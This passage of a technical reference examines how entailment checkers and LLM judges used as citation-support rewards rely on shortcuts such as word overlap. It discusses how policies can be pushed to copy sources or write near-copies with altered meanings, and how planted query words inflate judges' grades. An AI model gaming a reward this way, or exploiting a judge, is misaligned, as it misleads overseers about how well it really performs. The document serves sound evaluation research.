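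McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT without some sentence types, then tested it on those types to see whether it had learned more than the templates.

| Type left out of training | Right verdict | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| The senators paid in the office danced. / The senators paid in the office. | not entailed | 0% | 7% |
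| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | entailed | 100% | 0% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | entailed | 100% | 3% |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a source check. The training data still contained passive sentences with false hypotheses, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise never entails anything. It then rejected every faithful rewording from passive to active. If a source check used as a reward did the same, the repair would stop it from crediting unsupported claims but make it miss supported ones, and a model would take a greater risk than before by using its own wording.

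The repair partly carried over to other data. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On the dataset's false hypotheses, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Zhang and colleagues also found partial transfer when they trained DIIN, a smaller network, on scrambled Quora questions and tested it on scrambled Wikipedia sentences. Its area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect, was 46.0 with no scrambled training pairs, 70.5 with the Quora pairs and 92.9 with Wikipedia pairs.

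Negation was harder to fix. Hossain and colleagues added 70% of their new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. On the pairs from MNLI, which has the longest and most varied texts, RoBERTa's accuracy rose only from 64.0% to 67.3%. On the RTE pairs it rose from 64.4% to 88.2%, but nearly 79% of the negated RTE pairs have the same label, so part of that gain may come from the model learning which label is most common.

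*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) then tested a RoBERTa model, trained on both MNLI and these negated pairs, on a new construction in which the negation covers only part of a sentence. For example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off" implies that they did pull it off. The model still had particular trouble with negation next to a quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") and with words that contain a negation, like "never". Nearly all the earlier training data had used a plain "not".

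*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) ran general language models of increasing size on three negation tests, including the one from Hossain and colleagues, and found almost no gain from size alone. The largest model often did worse, even when the prompt stated that the task required reasoning about negation. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

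All these repairs require a person to identify the shortcut first. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested whether an automatic search could find it. The search reliably found quirks of style and the word "because" as a sign of the neutral label, but it never found word overlap in any run. Its methods used either word statistics for single sentences or a language model to read the pairs, and neither captured how the two sentences relate. On HANS, the targeted fix only tied with adding counterexamples uniformly for the same amount of computing.

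Another fix targets cases where a checker fails to recognize that a source supports a claim. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) trains a checker to represent different wordings of the same claim in similar ways. Producing the rewordings is difficult because a paraphrase that alters a name, date, quantity or negation can change the correct verdict. Training on a claim paired with such a paraphrase would teach the checker to ignore the details that VitaminC tests.

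### The small checkers now used in rewards

There seem to be no published results for the MiniCheck models, including the one that Pham and colleagues used as a reward, on HANS, PAWS, VitaminC or any similar test of word overlap. AlignScore has been tested on the altered names and numbers described earlier, but those cover only a narrow kind of edit.

The paired documents in MiniCheck's training data may not prevent the shortcut either, because leaving out a supporting sentence usually removes shared words too. The document that supports the claim is therefore probably the one with more overlap, and a model could still learn to rely on word overlap. VitaminC's revisions avoid this problem because both versions of the source share about the same number of words with the claim.

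The closest recent evidence comes from *ThinknCheck*, in which Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter checker to write a short piece of reasoning before its verdict. On LLM-AggreFact, a large benchmark of human-labelled claims, it scored 78.1, against 77.4 for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. When Rao and colleagues sorted their checker's mistakes on that benchmark, overlap was the most common type at 5.3%, ahead of failures to combine evidence at 4.6%. But their analysis had no control. A checker can wrongly accept a claim that shares many words with its source for some other reason, and only testing a matched claim with different wording would show that overlap was the cause.

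Rao and colleagues also trained the checker itself with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts and a correct format. It scored 74.2, down from 78.1 without this step. They read through its errors and found that it now often accepted claims simply because they reused phrases from the document. The training did not reward overlap itself, so the checker, like models trained on MNLI, seems to have picked up this shortcut because it is easy to learn and usually right.

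One of their tests, GSMClaims, comes close to a matched-pair design, though it targets arithmetic. GPT-4o turned each of about 1,300 school maths problems into a document and two claims, one with the correct answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. If a document says that a shop sold 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, the claims might be that it sold 21 and that it sold 20. Both claims share the same words with the document, so word overlap can't separate them. MiniCheck scored 51.3% and the new checker 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

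Failing this test shows weak arithmetic, which is different from relying on word overlap. It still matters for a reward, because calculating a total from a source is a simple kind of synthesis, and MiniCheck can barely tell correct totals from incorrect ones. The score doesn't show whether it accepts or rejects most of these claims. Rejecting them would cause a policy to lose reward for correct sums, while accepting them would let it make up numbers.

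To guard against errors in the checker used for their reward, Pham and colleagues also score the same sentences with a smaller MiniCheck model and AlignScore. Agreement among the three makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of one model. But all three could have learned the same shortcut, especially since two are MiniCheck models.

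## Language-model judges tested on reworded and negated claims

Unlike entailment models, language-model judges usually get only a prompt, with no training in deciding whether a source supports a claim. They could still use word overlap as a shortcut, because shared words and support also go together in ordinary text, and the prompt can add a preference for shared wording.

The instructions given to a language-model judge matter a lot. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people rate the citations of individual statements from 1 to 5, then correlated those ratings with automatic scores. The correlation was 0.41 for an entailment model used as in ALCE's citation recall. For GPT-4o, it was 0.45 and 0.61 with two existing methods and 0.73 with the paper's own. Switching from the entailment model to GPT-4o therefore helped much less than choosing a good method for GPT-4o. People also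 rated qualities such as a source's credibility, so these correlations don't measure support alone.

### Eight judges on 624 citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a PricewaterhouseCoopers team had eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI check the same citations. The team generated a cited report on 25 topics, from sourdough baking to black holes, then edited about 60% of its claims. The 19 kinds of edit included wrong dates, negations, swapped causes and effects, and citations to real pages on the wrong topic. For each of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page, every judge decided whether the page was relevant and, separately, whether it supported the claim's facts.

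One edited claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum. The page is relevant, but one word makes the claim false. The claim resembles the near-copies that fooled entailment models on HANS.

The judges rejected about 86% of false claims made with the subtlest kinds of edit, such as mixing true and false elements, and nearly all negated claims. But the negation result is weaker than it seems, because a judge that rejected every negative statement would do just as well, and the team gives no separate results for correct claims that contain a negation.

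The judges' more common mistake was rejecting claims that the page supported. Their F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the judge accepts. Two judges with nearly equal F1 scores made very different mistakes. The last column is calculated from the F1 scores and the other published rates.

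| Judge | F1 | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 of 115 (18%) | about 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 of 115 (47%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

Only 18% of the claims in this benchmark are supported, far fewer than in a typical cited answer. If a policy wrote 100 claims, 90 of them supported, and the judges made errors at the same rates as on the benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 16 supported claims and accept one unsupported claim. GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 42 supported claims and accept almost no unsupported ones. Used as a reward, GPT-OSS-120B would penalise nearly half of the policy's supported claims.

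Reliance on word overlap could explain this, but the judges may also have applied the prompt too strictly or missed evidence in a long page. The team didn't measure how many words each claim shares with its page, so the rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. A council of six judges, two of which were also among the eight being tested, first voted on every pair. A person then reviewed all the votes and settled those that weren't unanimous, including nearly a fifth of the factual-support verdicts. On these disputed verdicts, no council member agreed with the person more than 67% of the time. On the rest, the reviewer saw six matching votes and could easily have confirmed a mistake that all six judges shared. About 40% of the claims were unedited, yet only 18% of the pairs were labelled as supported, so more than half of the unedited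 claims seem to have failed too. A shared bias against rewording would affect the labels on unedited claims most, because no planted error explains those rejections.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes a general argument against replacing human labels with a jury of judges. A jury averages its members' different thresholds for support, but nothing ensures that the average is correct.

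### Errors from a working system

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the opposite mistake with *CITECHECK*, a Chinese dataset. They collected cited answers to 11,307 questions from a system that retrieves five documents per question. Professional annotators compared statements from these answers with the cited documents and found that about 9% lacked full support. The development and test sets each contain 500 of these natural errors and 500 supported statements.

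One answer wrongly says that if part of a hologram is missing, the information in that part is lost and the picture is incomplete. The source says this about ordinary photographs in almost the same words, so a reader who only skims for matching phrases would accept the answer.

The unsupported statements in the test sets are real mistakes, but GPT-4o created those in the training set by editing the cited documents. It found the passages that support a statement and grouped them by the information they support. It then edited one group to remove the support, either by changing a detail or by deleting the information while keeping the document coherent. Annotators checked the results, and the training set has 2,449 examples of each kind. Like VitaminC's revisions, the changed details remove the support but leave most of the words that the statement and document share.

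The table gives accuracy on the development set. The first three models are prompted judges, and the fourth is a small model fine-tuned on the training set.

| Model | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 97.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 99.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 91.2% |

The fine-tuned model has the best balanced accuracy, at 91.4%, but it might not make the best reward. The system that wrote these answers gets about nine statements in 100 wrong. At that rate, GPT-4o would wrongly reject about three statements in 100 and wrongly accept about three. The fine-tuned model would make more mistakes in total, wrongly accepting about one and wrongly rejecting about eight. Wrong rejections penalise a policy for writing its own sentences.

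The judges' results on the two benchmarks probably differ because CiteCheck's judges are older, its prompt and language are different, and its errors come from a system that usually stays close to its sources. Xu and colleagues didn't split their results by word overlap, so those results don't show whether shared wording made the judges miss the hologram error and others like it.

### Claims slightly stronger than their source

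Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested newer judges on smaller errors. Their benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one is as strong as the passage allows and the other is slightly too strong. For example, one passage says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim drops the "may". In another pair, the passage puts a measure of how fast Ebola spreads between 1.5 and 2.0, and the stronger claim gives 2.0.

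Four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) scored each claim separately as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. A judge fails a pair of claims if it scores the exaggerated one at least as high as the accurate one. With an ordinary support prompt, the judges failed 47.2% of pairs. When told to check whether the evidence justifies a claim that strong, they failed 24.5%. Naming the benchmark's five kinds of exaggeration in the prompt didn't reduce failures further, and a prompt with irrelevant criteria raised them to 50.9%.

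These failures show that current judges often miss the small changes in wording that a faithful writer has to get right, but they don't show that shared words cause the failures. A simple count of shared words ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly, because the accurate claim usually keeps more of the passage's wording. A judge that relied on overlap would therefore get many of these pairs right. The shared-word count failed fewer pairs than the judges did with the ordinary prompt, but this comparison is unfair to the judges because their three-level scale produces many ties, and each tie counts as a failure.

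### Query words planted in irrelevant passages

The most direct experiments on shared words come from search evaluation, where judges grade how well a passage answers a query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) made nonsense passages by drawing 100 words at random from a collection of English texts and inserting a search query at a random position. These passages don't answer the query, so the right grade is 0 on a scale from 0 to 3.

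With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3 (perfectly relevant). Two longer prompts lowered that share, as did scattering the query's words instead of inserting the query whole. In real passages that both human assessors and the judge had graded as irrelevant, the inserted words raised the grade more often, but usually only to 1. They mostly did not raise GPT-4o's grades, especially in the nonsense passages.

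Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, just as they had not for entailment models. GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as the assessors agree with each other. But the passages it wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

The effect doesn't appear in every judge. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports a similar experiment with two other judges. Inserting the query or its keywords generally had little or no effect on them, but inserting whole sentences misled them badly.

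Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of shared words from the effect of meaning more carefully. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and LLM judges had graded as irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answers the question without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size. Another contains "goldfish" and "grow" but says only that the words appear together as an example of word grouping. A third repeats the query.

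The four judges were small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Gemma gave the word-grouping sentence about the same grades as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave it 0. Repeating the query led Gemma to grade most of the irrelevant passages as perfectly relevant, but Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust to this. Most judges gave the real answer only a 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues interpret these grades as evidence that the judges fail to recognise meaning without shared words, but grade 2 usually means that the answer is hidden among irrelevant text, which describes these passages well.

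These results are limited because they concern search relevance, which differs from support. A passage that contradicts a claim can still be highly relevant to it, and sharing words with a query is often good evidence of relevance. The experiments show that some judges give credit for words alone, and that newer or stronger models tend to do so less. They don't measure how often judges that check citations do this.

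### The missing comparison for current judges

No published study seems to test current frontier judges on claims whose word overlap with the source varies while support stays fixed. Several studies come close but vary something else. For example, *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) relates judges' biases to the overlap between a generated summary and one written by a person.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) sorts claims about videos into four groups, by how many nouns they share with the transcript and how similar they are to it in meaning. Claims low on both measures were the most likely to be judged unsupported. Systems may make more mistakes when they move away from the source. But the verdicts came from three judges, so the same pattern would appear if the systems were accurate and the judges tended to reject reworded claims.

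Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used matched items to test more recent judges on a related task, spotting outdated citations. An answer cites an internet standard, and the judge has to decide whether a newer document has replaced it. In some pairs the newer document did replace the standard, and in others it only amended it. The judges saw titles, dates and abstracts, but Shah and colleagues had removed any sentence that stated the replacement.

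| Judge | Replacements caught, near-identical titles | Amendments wrongly called replacements, near-identical titles | Replacements caught, different titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 33 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 7 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 15 |

No judge mistook an amendment for a replacement when the titles differed. The judges therefore seem to treat resemblance between two documents as evidence that one replaced the other. Shah and colleagues hesitate to call this a shortcut, because resemblance is usually good evidence of replacement. They also found, after the runs, that matching the titles hadn't made the rest of the text equally similar for both kinds of pair. Among pairs with near-identical titles, the median similarity between abstracts was 0.80 for replacements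 and 0.17 for amendments. A judge could have used this difference to tell them apart without working out what the documents do.

### A test with four cells

Anyone who plans to use a judge as a reward can run the missing comparison on that judge. As *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) notes for biomedical evidence, a claim can share many words with a source that doesn't support it, or few words with one that does. The test therefore needs both supported and unsupported claims at high and low overlap. The invented source from the start of this reference, "The ferry company Norlin bought its rival Estra in 2011", gives one claim of each kind.

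| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap (100%) | Norlin bought its rival Estra. | Estra bought its rival Norlin. |
| Low overlap (33%) | Norlin took over a competitor, Estra. | Estra took over a competitor, Norlin. |

The two claims in each row contain the same words, and the two in each column mean the same thing, so each row and each column is a matched pair. Writing all four claims from one source also keeps its length and difficulty constant.

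Sources should come from the documents the policy will retrieve, at their full length, because judges may miss evidence in long pages. A person or a model writes the low-overlap claims by replacing ordinary words and changing the sentence structure, but keeps names, figures, dates, negations and words like "may". The high-overlap and low-overlap versions of an unsupported claim should contain the same error, so that neither version has an error that's easier to spot. The errors should vary across sources and include swapped roles, altered figures, dropped conditions and exaggerated certainty. Some supported claims should contain "not", and some unsupported claims should lack a "not" that the source contains, so that a judge can't score well by rejecting every negative claim.

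Overlap should be measured after the claims are written, over the whole text that the judge will see. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives average overlaps of 0.047 to 0.122 for four fact-checking datasets, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined. This measure doesn't suit the test, because a claim of 15 different words copied from a passage with 150 would score only 0.10. Dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the claim gives 100% for the same copy. A reasonable rule is to put claims above 80% in the high-overlap cells and those below 40% in the low-overlap cells, and discard the rest.

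People then need to check every item, because edits don't always have the intended effect. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on legal citations, annotators agreed in only 84–88% of cases that a deliberately corrupted citation no longer supported the text. If 14 of 100 claims labeled unsupported were in fact supported, a perfect judge would appear to wrongly credit 14% of them.

For ForceBench, Wang and colleagues had two annotators review every item separately and settled their disagreements afterwards. They told the annotators to judge only whether the passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The same procedure works here, but the annotators also shouldn't know which cell an item belongs to or see any model's verdict, because seeing a verdict could carry the judge's bias into the labels. They should also confirm that the two claims in each column mean the same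 thing.

The judge should receive each claim in a separate request, with the prompt and pass threshold that the reward will use. Recording the judge's stated reason also helps. In the test on outdated standards, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer standard, but none of its objections was that the standard was out of date. A judge can also correctly reject a claim for the wrong reason, such as rejecting a swapped claim because the source "doesn't mention" the purchase.

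### Worked figures

Suppose a judge gets these results, which are invented, with 100 claims in each cell.

| | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 98% | 22% |
| Low overlap | 81% | 4% |
| Difference due to wording | 17 points of lost credit | 18 points of false credit |

The judge is right on 98 + 78 + 81 + 96 = 353 of the 400 claims, or 88%. But sharing wording with the source raises the pass rate of unsupported claims by 18 points, and using different wording lowers the pass rate of supported claims by 17 points. These two effects account for 35 of the judge's 47 errors. A judge that passed 88% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones at both levels of overlap would be just as accurate without relying on word overlap.

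The two differences are about the same size, but lost credit causes nearly all of the distortion in the reward, as in the earlier example. If 98% of copied sentences and 88% of authored ones are truly supported, as in that example, and all authored sentences have low overlap, then copied sentences pass 96.5% of the time and authored ones 71.8%, a gap of 0.247. With a perfect checker the gap would be 0.10. Removing the false credit would only reduce it to 0.244, while removing the lost credit would reduce it to 0.098. False credit would matter more if training taught the policy to write near-copies with altered meanings. Real authored sentences also reuse some of the source's words, so the true gap would probably be smaller than 0.247.

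With 100 claims per cell, the results are rough. If we treat the cells as independent samples, the 95% interval is about 9 to 25 points for the lost credit and 9 to 27 points for the false credit. A sample this size is enough to detect a large shortcut, but detecting one of five points would take several hundred claims per cell.

If the test finds a wording effect, the next step is to run the same claims with a different prompt. The cause may be an instruction like the one for DeepRubric's citation judge, and rewriting it might be enough to remove the effect. If the effect remains under several prompts, the judge itself is more likely the cause. The builder should set aside some of the sources before trying prompts, because a prompt chosen for its score on one set of claims will probably do better on that set than on new ones.

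## Copied and self-written sentences compared in ordinary model output

Researchers design matched claims to test how a checker behaves, but a support reward scores ordinary model output, where copied and self-written sentences differ in more than their wording. For example, a model may copy when a source states the answer outright and use its own words when the source doesn't.

### Three checkers on the same answers

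Pham and colleagues ran three checkers (the one used in the reward, the smaller MiniCheck, and AlignScore) on the eight answers per question that their four models wrote before training. The questions came from ASQA, ELI5, RAGTruth (a collection of model responses in which people marked unsupported text) and ClapNQ (search questions that need a connected answer from one passage). The table gives the share of sentences that each checker marked as unsupported, averaged over the four models.

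| Questions | Reward's checker: authored / copied | Smaller MiniCheck: authored / copied | AlignScore: authored / copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 19.5% / 5.8% | 19.4% / 6.5% | 15.6% / 7.5% |
| RAGTruth | 10.0% / 4.3% | 15.5% / 7.9% | 7.7% / 5.2% |
| ClapNQ | 6.5% / 2.0% | 15.6% / 6.7% | 5.1% / 0.8% |
| ELI5 | 26.8% / 6.0% | 30.6% / 8.9% | 18.3% / 8.7% |

Self-written sentences failed more often than copied ones in 47 of 48 comparisons, which covered four models, four sets of questions and three checkers. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth under AlignScore, where 6.2% of self-written sentences and 6.7% of copied ones failed. Copied sentences can fail because up to half of their words may be new, and because checkers sometimes reject text that the source supports.

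Both checkers rejected self-written sentences more often than copied ones, but the size of the gap differed. In Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ELI5 questions, the reward's checker rejected 23.9% of self-written sentences and 3.0% of copied ones, a gap of about 21 points. AlignScore rejected 10.7% of the same self-written sentences and 8.5% of the copied ones, a gap of about two points. Either the reward's checker rejects many self-written sentences that are supported, or AlignScore accepts many that are not, or both.

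Pham and colleagues also had Google's Gemma-4-31B judge the authored sentences, with a cut-off chosen to match human labels. On RAGTruth's labelled responses, this judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, against 0.75 for the reward's checker. On ELI5, it rejected 6.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 27.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's, while the reward's checker rejected about 24% for both models. The reward's checker may well be rejecting many supported sentences from Qwen3.5-9B, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the judge scored one answer per question instead of eight.

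Two annotators read one random sentence authored by Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 ELI5 questions and found 33.2% unsupported, more than any of the checkers did. So the checkers don't seem too strict with this model's authored sentences overall, and the model's lower pass rate for authored text probably reflects real mistakes.

### What people found in RAGTruth

The best evidence that copied text contains fewer errors comes from human labels rather than a checker. Pham and colleagues used the same five-word copying rule to sort 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth's labelled responses into copied and self-written. People had marked errors in 12.2% of the self-written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate falls steadily as the share of copied text rises, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

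The sources support about 98.1% of these copied sentences and 87.8% of the self-written ones, so a perfect checker would reward a copied sentence about 0.103 more on average. The reward's checker produced a gap of 0.111 for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Because the two gaps come from different datasets and models, the difference between them doesn't measure the checker's bias. But the comparison does show that a gap of this size can arise even when the checker doesn't use word overlap as a shortcut.

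### Why a rising pass rate doesn't prove a shortcut

Pham and colleagues also looked at authored sentences alone, to see whether the preference for copied text depends on the cutoff for counting a sentence as copied. They took about 22,000 non-empty authored sentences that Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote on ASQA and RAGTruth, ranked them by ROUGE-L similarity to the closest sentence in the passages, and split them into thirds. ROUGE-L counts words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

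| Authored sentences | Mean ROUGE-L | Accepted by the reward's checker | Accepted by the smaller MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar third | 0.27 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Middle third | 0.40 | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Most similar third | 0.57 | 91.4% | 89.2% |

They conclude that the preference for copying comes from the checker and doesn't depend on the threshold. The figures support the claim about the threshold, since acceptance rises well below the level at which a sentence counts as copied. But they don't show that the checker is making mistakes, because no person has labelled the sentences in these thirds. Human labels on RAGTruth also improve by about 13 points from the least copied sentences to the most copied. If sentences that stray further from the source contain more real errors, a perfect checker's acceptance rate would also rise with copying.

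Word overlap and true support are confounded in ordinary model output because they rise together. A checker would therefore accept sentences similar to their source more often whether it relied on overlap or judged support accurately.

Whether the passages contain the answer also confounds the comparison. When they don't, a model that answers anyway has to use its own words and knowledge. Pham and colleagues had the Gemma judge mark which questions the passages answer, and it marked only 248 of 1,000 on ELI5. On those questions, the judge rejected 10.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's self-written sentences, compared with 27.9% over all ELI5 questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 17.2% and 38.7%. So a large part of the error rate for self-written sentences comes from trying to answer without evidence, not from rewording. Copying a sentence from an off-topic passage would pass the check without answering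 the question any better.

Comparing answers to the same question removes this difference, because they all draw on the same passages. Among the eight answers to each question, those that copied more earned a higher support reward on average, for every model and every set of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight raised the copy share in every case, before any training. This is stronger evidence of an incentive to copy, but it doesn't show how much of the extra reward is deserved, because an answer that copies more may also contain fewer mistakes.

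To separate checker bias from real differences in support, one can change the wording while keeping the support fixed, as in the four-cell test, or have people label the same sentences that the checker scored. Labeling takes less work for ordinary output. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third. If people found that 90% of those sentences were supported, the checker would be under-rewarding sentences whose wording differs more from the source. If they found 75%, the rise in the table would mostly reflect real differences in support.

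### The same problem in summarisation

Researchers encountered this confound earlier in automatic summarisation, where a system condenses one document. Summaries range from extractive (copied from the document) to abstractive (reworded). In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) collected human judgements on five summarisation systems and two sets of news articles. Reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail set stay close to the article, while those in XSum are single sentences written largely in new words. The systems learned these styles. One of them, a pointer-generator network, copied 35% of its CNN/DailyMail summary sentences whole and another 34% as unbroken pieces of a source sentence. On XSum, it copied none in either way.

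Annotators rated 200 meaningful sentences for each system on each dataset. The faithfulness score is the average share of annotators who called a sentence faithful. The pointer-generator scored 70% on CNN/DailyMail and 40% on XSum, while BERTSUM, a stronger system, scored 95% and 61%. Durmus and colleagues left out exact copies and substrings because they assumed these were very likely to be faithful, so the scores compare light editing with heavy rewording and do not cover verbatim text.

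Rewording does not account for all of the drop on XSum. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, avoided XSum because earlier work had found that almost 77% of its reference summaries contain information missing from the article. A model trained on such summaries learns to add information too. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM was more faithful than the pointer-generator even though 39% of its three-word sequences were new, against 13% for the pointer-generator. A better model can therefore reword more without making more errors.

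Human labels are also weaker evidence on heavily reworded text. On XSum, only about 70–72% of annotators agreed with the majority on a typical sentence, and the minimum possible with two choices is 50%. On CNN/DailyMail, the figure was 76–77% for three systems and 95% for BERTSUM. If annotators find it harder to spot support for reworded sentences, they will mark some supported sentences as errors. The RAGTruth labels could have the same weakness.

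Durmus and colleagues found that automatic measures of faithfulness, including entailment models, agreed much less with human judgments on highly abstractive summaries. Their own measure generates questions from the summary, has another model answer them from the document, and passes the summary if its answers match the document's. It was the only measure they tested that correlated with human scores on XSum. It compares short answers instead of whole sentences, but it still scores them by how well they match, so an answer in different words could lose credit.

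### The trade-off curve and what lies above it

If copying alone makes summaries more faithful, a method can seem to improve faithfulness just by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues controlled for this. They measured extractiveness by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They split the training examples into quarters by the coverage of the reference summaries and fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, separately on each quarter. This training doesn't target faithfulness, so any difference in faithfulness between the four models should come from how much they learned to copy.

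Three annotators judged whether each of 200 summaries per model was faithful. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models had coverage of 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%, and faithfulness scores of 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%, respectively. Joining these points on a plot gives the faithfulness–abstractiveness trade-off curve, which shows how faithful a model of this kind becomes only by copying more.

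A system above the curve is more faithful than a control model that copies equally much. A system on the curve could have got its score by copying, and one below it is less faithful than the control. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference from the curve effective faithfulness. The table compares four systems on Gigaword with the curve, using a straight line between its nearest points. The baseline is BART trained on all the data. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and the DAE method trains only on the words that an automatic metric considers factual. The selector picks the most abstractive output from the four control models that a fine-tuned checker accepts.

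| System | Coverage | Human faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE training beat the baseline by three to four points, but neither beats the control. Ladhak and colleagues infer that most of the gain from such methods comes from being more extractive. The Gigaword figures don't fully support this. The curve is nearly flat at these levels of coverage and rises by less than a point between the baseline and Loss Truncation, so extra copying explains little of Loss Truncation's gain of almost four points. The baseline scores below the curve, and the two methods mostly raise scores back to it. With 200 summaries per system, each score is uncertain by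 several points, so differences of about one point from the curve mean little. On WikiHow, their other dataset, DAE training scored above the curve.

The selector copied much less than the baseline and still scored slightly higher with people, so the trade-off isn't fixed. When the researchers used the human judgements to choose the most abstractive faithful output of the four models, coverage was 63.6% and faithfulness 98.0%. The faithfulness figure is probably too high, because the same judgements were used to choose the summaries and to score them. Still, at least one of the four models had usually written a faithful summary, so a method that can recognise it doesn't need to fall back on copying.

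Ladhak and colleagues also ran three automatic metrics on their models' Gigaword output, and models with higher coverage scored higher on all three. Human scores rose with coverage too, the same pattern as in Pham and colleagues' data. Ladhak and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Dreyer and colleagues that also argues for taking extractiveness into account but does not propose a way to reduce the trade-off.

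The same control would work for cited answers. A developer could produce control models that copy different amounts, have people label their answers, and check whether a newly trained model is more reliable than a control that copies as much. If the checker supplied the labels instead, its errors would carry over into the control. Plotting reliability against copying twice, once from human labels and once from the checker's verdicts on the same answers, would show how far the checker differs from people at each level of copying.

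### How researchers measure copying, and what they miss

These results depend on how researchers measure copying. The five-word rule requires an unbroken run of five matching words, while ROUGE-L allows gaps. The version of ROUGE-L used here divides the length of the longest shared sequence by the length of the claim. Coverage does not depend on the order of the copied pieces. Density, which Ladhak and colleagues also define, is the average length of those pieces.

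The invented claims about the ferry company Norlin show how the measures differ. The first repeats a source sentence, and the last draws on both sources.

| Claim | Right verdict | Five-word match | ROUGE-L | Coverage | Density (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry company Norlin bought its rival Estra in 2011. (copy) | supported | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 10 |
| The ferry company Norlin purchased its rival Estra during 2011. (close paraphrase) | supported | 0% | 0.80 | 80% | 2.7 |
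| Norlin took over a competitor, Estra. (free paraphrase) | supported | 0% | 0.33 | 33% | 1 |
| The ferry company Estra bought its rival Norlin in 2011. (roles swapped) | unsupported | 0% | 0.80 | 100% | 2 |
| The Estra deal made money far sooner than Norlin's previous ones. (synthesis) | supported | 0% | 0.18 | 36% | 1 |

The five-word rule counts close paraphrase as authored, although the writer has added nothing. The authored group in the comparisons above therefore mixes close paraphrase, free paraphrase, synthesis and invention. About 11% of the untrained models' authored sentences fall just under the cutoff, with 40–50% of their words in copied runs. If close paraphrases contain nearly as few errors as copies, as the thirds suggest, the error rate for the whole authored group understates the risk of error in freer writing.

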